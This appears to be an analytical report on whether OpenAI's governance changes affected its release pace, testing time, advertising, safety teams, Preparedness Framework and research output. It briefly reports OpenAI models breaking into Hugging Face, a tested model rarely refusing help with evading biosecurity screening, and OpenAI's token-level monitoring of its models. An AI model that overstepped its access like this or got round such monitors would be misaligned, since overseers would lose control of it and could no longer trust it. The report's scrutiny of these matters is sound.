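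Counting every model, by contrast, makes releases look more frequent. OpenAI released its flagships GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. In between, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna together, then GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Including these reduces the average interval from 75 days to 19. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained those two models with methods similar to Astra's to make the same advances faster and more affordable, so they add choice and lower prices more than they advance the frontier.

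Published counts differ just as widely, so a critic and a defender of OpenAI could each cite an accurate one that supports their case. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 11 major releases from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which uses a much broader list, counts 63 from OpenAI and 27 from Anthropic.

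OpenAI's flagship releases have also slowed recently. The three intervals from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 averaged 44 days, and the three from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 69. Safety decisions may explain part of this. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) noted that OpenAI paused some work on its most capable models and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months before GPT-6.2 appeared. Such a slowdown would be unlikely under a board that always chose speed, but three intervals are too few to establish a trend.

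### Shorter tests with the same priorities

A lab that releases smaller upgrades more often will spend less time testing each one, even if it cares about safety as much as before. Suppose a lab tests one large upgrade a year for 24 weeks. If it splits that upgrade into six smaller ones and tests each for four weeks, testing time per launch falls by five-sixths, but the total stays the same.

However, a lab that compares each model only with the one before it might judge every small change harmless and miss that the latest model is far more dangerous than the first. An upgrade can also weaken safeguards without adding much capability. SecureBio found no distinct jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. But when it tested an early version with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the model, unlike earlier ones, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio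 reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection, and a three-week test was long enough to find it.

Automation can also shorten tests without making them less thorough. Ten people who each check 100 answers a day need ten days to check 10,000, while software might do it in an hour. This part of OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is plausible, at least for tests that already exist.

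Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Windows Central reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. A company that tested for only a few days would have missed them, however efficient its software.

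Short tests can also fail to show how capable a model is. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested. But it could not confidently say how capable they might be if testers did more to bring out their abilities. That uncertainty matters more for safety than the score, because a model that fails a dangerous task in a hurried test might still be able to do it.

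Charnock and colleagues warned that longer tests take up a lab's staff time, may delay releases, and give the model longer to change, so that testers end up assessing a different version from the one the public gets. They also noted that some recent evaluations had allowed more time and given testers access to models' written reasoning. A week with that access might reveal more than a month without it, so a test's length alone is a poor measure of its thoroughness.

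### Advertising in ChatGPT

Model launches are weak evidence of investors' influence, because a better model can serve both the mission and revenue. Advertising is a clearer test, because OpenAI can make a model safer or more useful without selling ads.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and OpenAI was extending them to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. There had been 20,000 advertisers in late August, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported. In September, OpenAI said ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, and it was on course for $2.5 billion in bookings for 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

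OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT more than two years after the board change, but less than four months after the October 2025 restructuring, which gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In May 2024, Altman was still saying at Harvard that he saw ads as a last resort. The timing therefore fits the change in structure much better than the change of directors. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) linked the October expansion to a possible stock market listing, for which growing revenue would be useful.

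But the need for cash would also explain the timing, and The Information described ads as a way to help cover the cost of AI. The $2.5 billion in ad revenue is about 7% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that the press reported for 2026, and less than 6% of the reported $45 billion cash burn. That is far too little to end OpenAI's dependence on investors, though ads may reassure them that free users can one day bring in enough revenue to cover their costs.

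OpenAI says that ads support free and cheap access around the world, which is part of its mission. The ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. The new markets include Bangladesh and Cambodia, where few people can afford the expensive plans. OpenAI's explanation is credible, but an investor who cared only about profit would also start with people who pay little or nothing, because ads might drive away the customers who pay the most.

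OpenAI's next decisions would help distinguish the two motives. If ad income pays for more generous free plans, that would support the mission explanation. If free plans stay the same while ads multiply or spread to more expensive subscriptions, the investor explanation would be stronger. The evidence so far shows that OpenAI gave revenue more weight in 2026 than in 2024. The chief executive was the same, and the board already had most of the powers it has under the present structure.

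### The pace at rival labs

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculated the average gap between flagship text models at several labs. The 2026 figures run to mid-July.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |

The gap between releases fell by 66% at OpenAI and by 75% at Anthropic, although nobody replaced most of Anthropic's board at once. So OpenAI did not speed up more than its closest rival after its board change. This comparison falls short of a difference-in-differences estimate because the figures start in 2024, and the two labs may have been on different paths before then. The figures also depend on the choices of one commentator, Segreto, who puts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 when the true gap was closer to three years.

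He attributed part of the acceleration to labs releasing improvements as they come instead of saving them for a big annual release, a switch each lab can make only once. Making that switch would shorten the time between releases at any lab, whoever was on its board.

Not every rival sped up, though. Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026 by Segreto's count, and *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, out of five labs, had accelerated. If competition alone set the pace, Google should have sped up too. The cost of computing may explain the pattern better, because OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside money while Google can pay for its models from its other businesses. In 10 of 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, AI researchers mentioned financial pressure as a reason for labs to release even models that could automate AI research. The management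 scholar Ethan Mollick suggested another possibility, that the two labs' own AI systems were already speeding up their work.

Google's slower pace did not last into the autumn. In November 2026, Google launched three models in nine days, within the same ten days that Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagships, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The three companies have very different owners, but they were more likely watching one another than picking dates independently.

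Outside testing was also short at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the same year that testers of OpenAI's o3 complained of having only days. Anthropic may have felt pressure to keep up with OpenAI, in which case OpenAI's new board could have contributed to the short tests at both labs. But a lab can clearly give testers this little time without getting a new board.

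## Safety teams, resources and written commitments at OpenAI

Testing time, staff, computing power and written rules are all signs of how much effort a lab puts into safety. At OpenAI, the last three have changed since the board did, and parts of that history began under the old directors.

### The teams OpenAI opened and closed

The departure with the largest consequences came in late 2020, under the old board, when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei has since denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove him out, saying that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted. A lab can evidently lose many of its most safety-minded researchers without a change of control.

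In 2023, under its old board, OpenAI set up two teams to work on dangers that had mostly not appeared yet. The Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The Preparedness team had to assess whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI later ran two smaller teams, one to advise on readiness for AGI and one to promote the company's mission.

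| Team | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026 by press accounts, which OpenAI disputes |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 |

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment within days. Sutskever said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike said that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that safety had come second to products, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed him in August. But Schulman said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research.

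The board crisis probably weakened Superalignment, even if no new director ever made a decision about it. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) reports that Sutskever did not come back to the office after Altman's return. A research team that competes with product teams for chips needs a senior advocate, and Superalignment lost its most senior one in the week the board changed. But the cause was Sutskever's break with Altman, which could have hurt the team just as much under directors who cared more about safety.

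Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and the company moved his team's members elsewhere. He said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. Murati had resigned a month earlier, saying she wanted time for her own projects. Feldman and colleagues cite press reports in which insiders connected her exit with OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. By then nine of OpenAI's eleven founders had left or taken extended leave.

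More safety leaders left in 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety; Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief; and Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment before becoming chief futurist. But it also lists the chief revenue officer, who lasted less than a year, and the former chief operating officer. Senior people were leaving the commercial side too, so the safety departures alone are weak evidence that OpenAI was turning against safety.

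In the best-known count of lost safety staff, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. This was one person's estimate, and he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. It excludes the larger number of staff who work to stop today's products from giving harmful answers. Ordinary turnover could also account for some of the departures. If a quarter of OpenAI's staff left in a normal year, seven or eight of the 30 would have left anyway.

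### Whether the work moved or stopped

OpenAI usually replies that the work continues in other teams. The dispute over its Preparedness team is a good test of that reply because the two sides agree on most of the facts. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

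The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether this still counts as a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view. Jain may have one, but an executive running several groups has less time to notice that a model is moderately dangerous in two areas at once. Her seniority could also matter. A month earlier, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, had reported that the next head would lead both research and safety teams. That person could build safety into a model from the start, but would also have research deadlines, which someone who led only safety would not.

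Safety staff who are spread across a company and sit with its engineers learn about problems earlier and can often fix them themselves. But other work may crowd out their safety work. If 20 specialists move to product teams and spend half their time on features, the company has the equivalent of 10 left working on safety, though it still employs all 20.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many full-time-equivalent staff worked on each kind of risk, and how much computing power they used, before and after a team closed. It would also help to know whether the researchers stayed and continued their projects. If most did, the closure was an administrative change, but if they left or moved to other work, the company probably cut the research.

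Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment worked on questions that no customer was paying OpenAI to answer, so closing them fits the pattern of the converted hospitals. However, OpenAI created Mission Alignment under the new board, and small teams at a fast-growing company often don't last long.

### The pledge of computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. People often remember this as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much bigger promise. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would cover 20,000 of them. If it later had 2 million chips, those 20,000 would be 1% of the total.

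The team apparently never got close to even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. After ten months, OpenAI closed the team that was supposed to use the computing power, though it could say it still had time to deliver because the pledge ran for four years.

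In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new wording made the pledge easier to meet in one way, since filters and monitoring for commercial products could now count. It may also have made the pledge more demanding, because he no longer tied the 20% to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Without a published breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept either version.

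Another 20% figure, for the computing power used to monitor models, appeared in August 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to run detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. Suspicious activity goes to automated investigators, and serious alerts page staff, who should pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstated this by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the 20% is a share of the monitored work and not of all OpenAI's computing power. If the monitored work took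 up 30% of the total, monitoring would add about 6%.

It is still a large recurring expense, and OpenAI also accepted delays at the same time. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In the week after it moved Astra into more secure environments, the chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, so OpenAI slowed work on its most advanced model but put at least some of the chips to other uses.

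These measures show that the present board and management will commit resources to safety after an accident, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI was willing to commit beforehand. Constantin reported, citing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that the model that broke into Hugging Face was not under this monitoring because the company had underestimated it. Monitoring also protects OpenAI's business, whereas research on controlling future systems has no such immediate return. OpenAI promised in August to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment but gave no figure for staff or computing power.

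### How the Preparedness Framework changed

OpenAI's safety framework is the best evidence of what it has committed to, because both full versions are public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on 18 December, less than four weeks after the agreement that replaced the board. The Preparedness team had existed since October, so the previous directors may deserve some of the credit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version on 15 April. Under both versions, management makes decisions on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse them.

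| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Allowed only if risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing a model further | Allowed only if risk is "high" or lower after safeguards | Halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each covered release, and earlier if forecasts justify it |
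| Fine-tuned versions | Tests on versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question | Tests on versions that rarely refuse, with fine-tuning where expected access calls for it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as the advisory group specifies | Independent evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | No longer a priority |
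| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, management and board | A capabilities report on each covered model, to the advisory group |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Left to other policies |
| Models that act against their developers' wishes | Brief requirement at the critical level | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on three conditions |

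Two smaller edits affect the board's ability to supervise. In 2023 OpenAI promised that directors would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask" and that management would consult them when appointing the advisory group. Neither promise is in the 2025 rules on decision-making. The board's Safety and Security Committee can still demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for, which is much the same problem that Toner and McCauley had.

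The 2023 version also gave the Preparedness team a long list of duties, while the decision-making rules in the 2025 version give it none. If OpenAI did close the team in July 2026, that would have broken the 2023 rules but not the decision-making rules from 2025.

OpenAI had a good technical reason for changing the release rule. Under the first version, staff tested a model, added safeguards and ran the same tests again. A model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests would score well, even if a determined user could easily get around the refusals. The second version requires evidence about how strong each safeguard is. But the first version defined "medium" in writing for every risk, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly when a risk counts as sufficiently minimised under the second. This gave management more room to interpret the evidence.

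The 2025 revision set a stricter standard for cyber risk but a looser one for AI that improves itself. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level for cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across all software projects. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches the level sooner. For self-improvement, a model was critical in 2023 if it could do AI research fully autonomously, such as by finding a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 version, it has to be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months.

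Outside readers had mixed feelings about the revised framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected most to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a risk. OpenAI had argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed a response from society. Mowshowitz answered that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse the developer, particularly when the first version of the framework had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

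OpenAI now covers part of that risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The document includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. The 2025 version of the framework it accompanies had also moved persuasion to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

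The timing of the 2025 revision fits commercial pressure better than it fits the change of directors. The new board had been in place for almost 17 months, and the restructuring was still half a year away. The Financial Times had questioned OpenAI's fine-tuning tests four days before the revision, and o3 came out the day after it. OpenAI is unlikely to have rewritten a policy of this length in four days, so it was probably already planning to narrow the promise when the newspaper asked about it. OpenAI also gave more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them, so the faster pace of products had started to shape the safety rules, at least in part. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, presented the revision as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

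### The provision on rivals

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI change its safeguards if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

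The argument for this is that if a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a dangerous attack, OpenAI's refusal does little good and mostly inconveniences honest users. But a second unprotected source is rarely harmless, because it may be easier to use, reach more people or stay online after the first has closed.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little to limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, although the share of requests that got through would rise from 1% to 40%. Only the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI's own management makes, would prevent that. Still, the company has to announce any use of the provision, which gives critics and the board a chance to object and makes it harder to cut corners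 quietly than if there were no such rule.

### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first model at that level. Under the framework's 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August but continued training and evaluations that met its new security requirements.

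Whether OpenAI complied with its framework depends on when the duty to halt development began. OpenAI can argue that it began with the designation, which the company published together with the required safeguards. On a stricter reading, it began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger. The framework doesn't settle this, since it requires extra safeguards for a model that is only forecast to become Critical but is less clear about when development must stop.

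OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. It announced in August that the framework would evolve, but the September designation still referred readers to the 2025 version. Management therefore wrote the standard for its most dangerous model while preparing to release that model. The standard may be good, but a rule is harder to weaken if it was written before anyone knew which product it would delay.

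OpenAI has since added more internal checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The document acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. Oversight is less definite, since the advisory group and the board's committee "may" review these decisions.

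### What outside ratings measure

Two published ratings are attempts to reduce this kind of evidence to a score. One is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. OpenAI received a D+ in December 2024, a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December 2025.

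Those grades suggest improvement, but the Institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and the panel also changed. OpenAI also gained credit in July 2025 for being the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. The policy is useful to employees, but publishing it doesn't show that safety staff had more time or chips. Because the first edition appeared a year after the board change, the index can't be used to compare the new board with the old one.

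The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, has an edition from just before the change. Companies can score up to 100 points, one for each piece of information they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
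| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |

The scoring changed here as well. The researchers gathered the evidence themselves in 2023, asked companies to submit reports in 2024, and rewrote many of the indicators for 2025. Harder questions could therefore explain part of OpenAI's 14-point fall after 2024. But Anthropic faced the same questions, so the difference between the two companies is more informative than either score. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI lost 13 points and Anthropic gained 10, a difference-in-differences estimate of −23 points.

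Transparency is one of the few measures on which OpenAI clearly did worse than its closest rival, Anthropic, after the board change. But a single score from before the change can't show whether OpenAI was already becoming less transparent. It probably was, because it had withheld GPT-4's size and training details in March 2023. Anthropic also started from a lower score and had more room to improve. Transparency is also not the same as safety. A lab can lose points for keeping its training data secret, which may have no effect on how dangerous its models are, and it can gain points in the other index for a well-written policy that it doesn't follow.

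## What the labs publish

A lab that starts to favour commercial goals may publish less of its research, because papers help competitors and can make its products look bad. Papers are easier to study than staffing or computing power because they are dated and stay public. Anyone can still collect the papers OpenAI released under its old board, for example. But a paper appears only if the lab finished a project, wrote it up and chose to release it, and outsiders rarely learn about the projects a lab held back.

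### How to count a lab's papers

Counts of OpenAI's research output depend heavily on where a researcher looks. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, found 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which compares the vocabulary of OpenAI's research with that of its public statements, gathered 180 publications from almost the same years. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, credited OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. These totals are compatible because the first counts blog posts, the second counts publications, and the third counts shares of joint papers.

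Catalogues of research also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAlex, an open database, which had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They still seem to have missed the full record of a famous OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Their data give all of OpenAI's research 17,709 citations, so adding the missing ones would raise the company's total by almost three-quarters.

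The next decision is whose paper it is. Suppose a paper has four authors, two of them from OpenAI.

| Counting rule | OpenAI's credit |
|---|---|
| Any author from the lab | 1 paper |
| First author from the lab | 1 paper or none, depending on who comes first |
| Fractional authorship | 2 ÷ 4 = half a paper |

Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which splits credit for each paper equally among its authors. If a paper had four authors, two at one institution and the others at Anthropic and Stanford, the first institution would get half a paper and the other two a quarter each. Crediting every institution with at least one author would instead give all three a whole paper. The drawback of an equal split is that someone who led the project for a year gets no more credit than someone who helped for a week.

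Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted a paper if its first author was at one of three labs or if one of those labs had put it on its website. For Google DeepMind, they counted only DeepMind's papers until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and the combined group's papers afterwards. The count could therefore jump in 2023 even if neither group wrote more papers. Strauss and colleagues avoided this by combining Google and DeepMind throughout, but their figures include work from other parts of Google.

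Software now does much of the work of sorting papers by type of institution, and it makes mistakes. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) tested three language models on 100 records that they had checked by hand. The models classified each paper as coming from a university, a company or both, and got between 86 and 91 right. An error rate of around 10% matters little when comparing all companies with all universities, but it could hide a modest change at one lab.

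Researchers then have to decide what counts as safety work. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which left about half of their papers, and then had a language model remove those it classified as irrelevant. Their definition covers reliability, privacy and ethics. Delaney and colleagues included only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and they read the abstracts themselves. Finke gave a language model only the titles.

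Some research is hard to classify as either safety or product work. Training models on human preferences began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues counted it as safety research, and the category that includes it made up 31 of their 80 papers. Counting that whole category as product development would leave 49 safety papers.

### How secrecy can raise the safety share

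A lab publishes more safety papers as it grows, even if its priorities stay the same, so researchers often divide the number of safety papers by the lab's total number of papers. The total is a poor denominator, however, because labs withhold some kinds of research more than others. They have strong commercial reasons to withhold research on making models more capable, and fewer reasons to withhold most safety work.

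Suppose a lab writes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year. It used to publish everything, but now it holds back 60 of the capability papers.

| What the lab does | Safety papers written and published | Capability papers written | Capability papers published | Safety share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| Withholds 60 capability papers | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
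| Withholds them and halves its safety work | 10 | 80 | 20 | 33% |

In the second row, the safety share more than doubles even though the lab does the same research as before. In the third row, the lab has cut its safety work in half, but its safety share is still higher than when it was open. So a lab that became more commercial could appear more devoted to safety if it also became more secretive.

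Safety papers make up about 17% of the company papers counted by Strauss and colleagues. They list 255 safety papers from companies, after adjusting for authorship, and 1,272 under "All Generative AI". These figures add up to their overall company total of 1,527 only if the 1,272 excludes the safety papers, so the correct denominator is 1,527. Dividing 255 by 1,272 instead would overstate the share as 20%.

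A better denominator would be a lab's total research staff or computing power, including what goes into unpublished work, but labs disclose too little about either. Papers may also contain less than they used to, and a technical report that omits important details still counts as one publication. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that the number of AI publications kept growing while the developers of the most capable systems increasingly withheld their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters in their models.

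### What the companies study

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 kinds of research. The period runs from before OpenAI's board change to after it.

| Kind of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Working out how models reason internally | 19 |
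| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study them | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The list is now out of date. An early version omitted some relevant papers because of a fault in the code, which the researchers corrected in September 2024. The list also includes only safety papers, so it can't show whether safety was a growing or shrinking share of anyone's research.

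Commercial usefulness seems to affect which safety research the labs publish. Work in the largest category helps a company make a better chatbot. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little incentive to study three neglected areas: misaligned models built for research, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. But the labs may also have kept some work private for good reasons. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards, for instance, could help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

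Strauss and colleagues covered more companies and a longer period. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. After adjustment, this research made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' share is probably inflated, because they have more reason than universities to leave their other research unpublished.

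The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, medical or financial uses, persuasion and copyright. After the adjustment for authorship, the companies had about eight papers on misinformation and nine on medicine, while the universities had 53 on each.

This seems to be the opposite of what one would expect based on the converted hospitals, since many of these problems affect the companies' own customers. Strauss and colleagues argued that companies have a financial reason not to publish such work, because evidence that a product misleads or manipulates people could hurt sales and help someone sue. The labs may be doing a lot of this research without publishing the results. If so, commercial pressure could increase a type of safety work inside a lab while reducing the number of papers about it.

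### The fall in publications after 2023

Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that public research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline is across all generative AI papers, so safety research may not have fallen. They suggested that DeepMind might be publishing less to protect its competitive position, and that it had changed from a research lab into the home of Google's Gemini models.

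But the number of papers also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't usually hide research from commercial rivals, and AI research as a whole was growing. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 21,847 AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2023 and 33,061 from 2024, an increase of 51%. It's unlikely that three leading universities really cut back in that period, so part of the apparent fall may come from gaps in the database, which could have been slower to add recent papers. DeepMind's steeper drop probably also includes a real change, but the raw decline is likely to overstate it.

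Companies had also become less prominent at academic conferences well before OpenAI's board changed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Some of that fall could reflect growth in academic research rather than companies publishing less. Still, anyone who compared only 2022 with 2024 might attribute to recent events a trend that had already begun.

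### Whether OpenAI overtook Anthropic

Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and asked a language model how likely each was to be about safety. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concluded that someone who looked only at recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

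He said the measurement was accurate but doubted how well it reflected what he wanted to know. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

Readers found a more serious problem with Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Suppose the main site had 10 posts in one year, 6 of them about safety, and 20 posts two years later, 8 of them about safety. The safety share would seem to fall from 60% to 40%. But if the alignment site had 10 more safety posts in the later year, the true share would still be 60% (18 of 30).

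Leaving out the other site could explain the fall in Anthropic's share only if Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over time. If the site had always carried the same proportion, omitting it would have understated Anthropic's share every year without creating a downward trend. Finke accepted that he needed to add the missing posts in a second version, and the decline at Anthropic is unproven until someone does.

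Another reader objected that none of the labs publish most of their research on making language models more capable. Finke had assumed that successful results would appear after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier labs rarely share them at all. Greater secrecy about capabilities would raise safety's share of a lab's publications, so it might explain the rise at OpenAI but not the fall at Anthropic. Finke suggested that the people who build Anthropic's products had become more vocal, which would lower the safety share without any cut in safety research. DeepMind can also freely publish work on biology or physics that reveals little about Gemini, and those papers make safety look like a smaller part of its research.

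The count also weights every post equally. A lab might publish one safety paper, which took ten people a year, and nine product-related posts, which each took one person a month. Safety would then make up 10% of the posts but 93% of the working time. Finke proposed weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help, though authors can spend very different amounts of time on a project.

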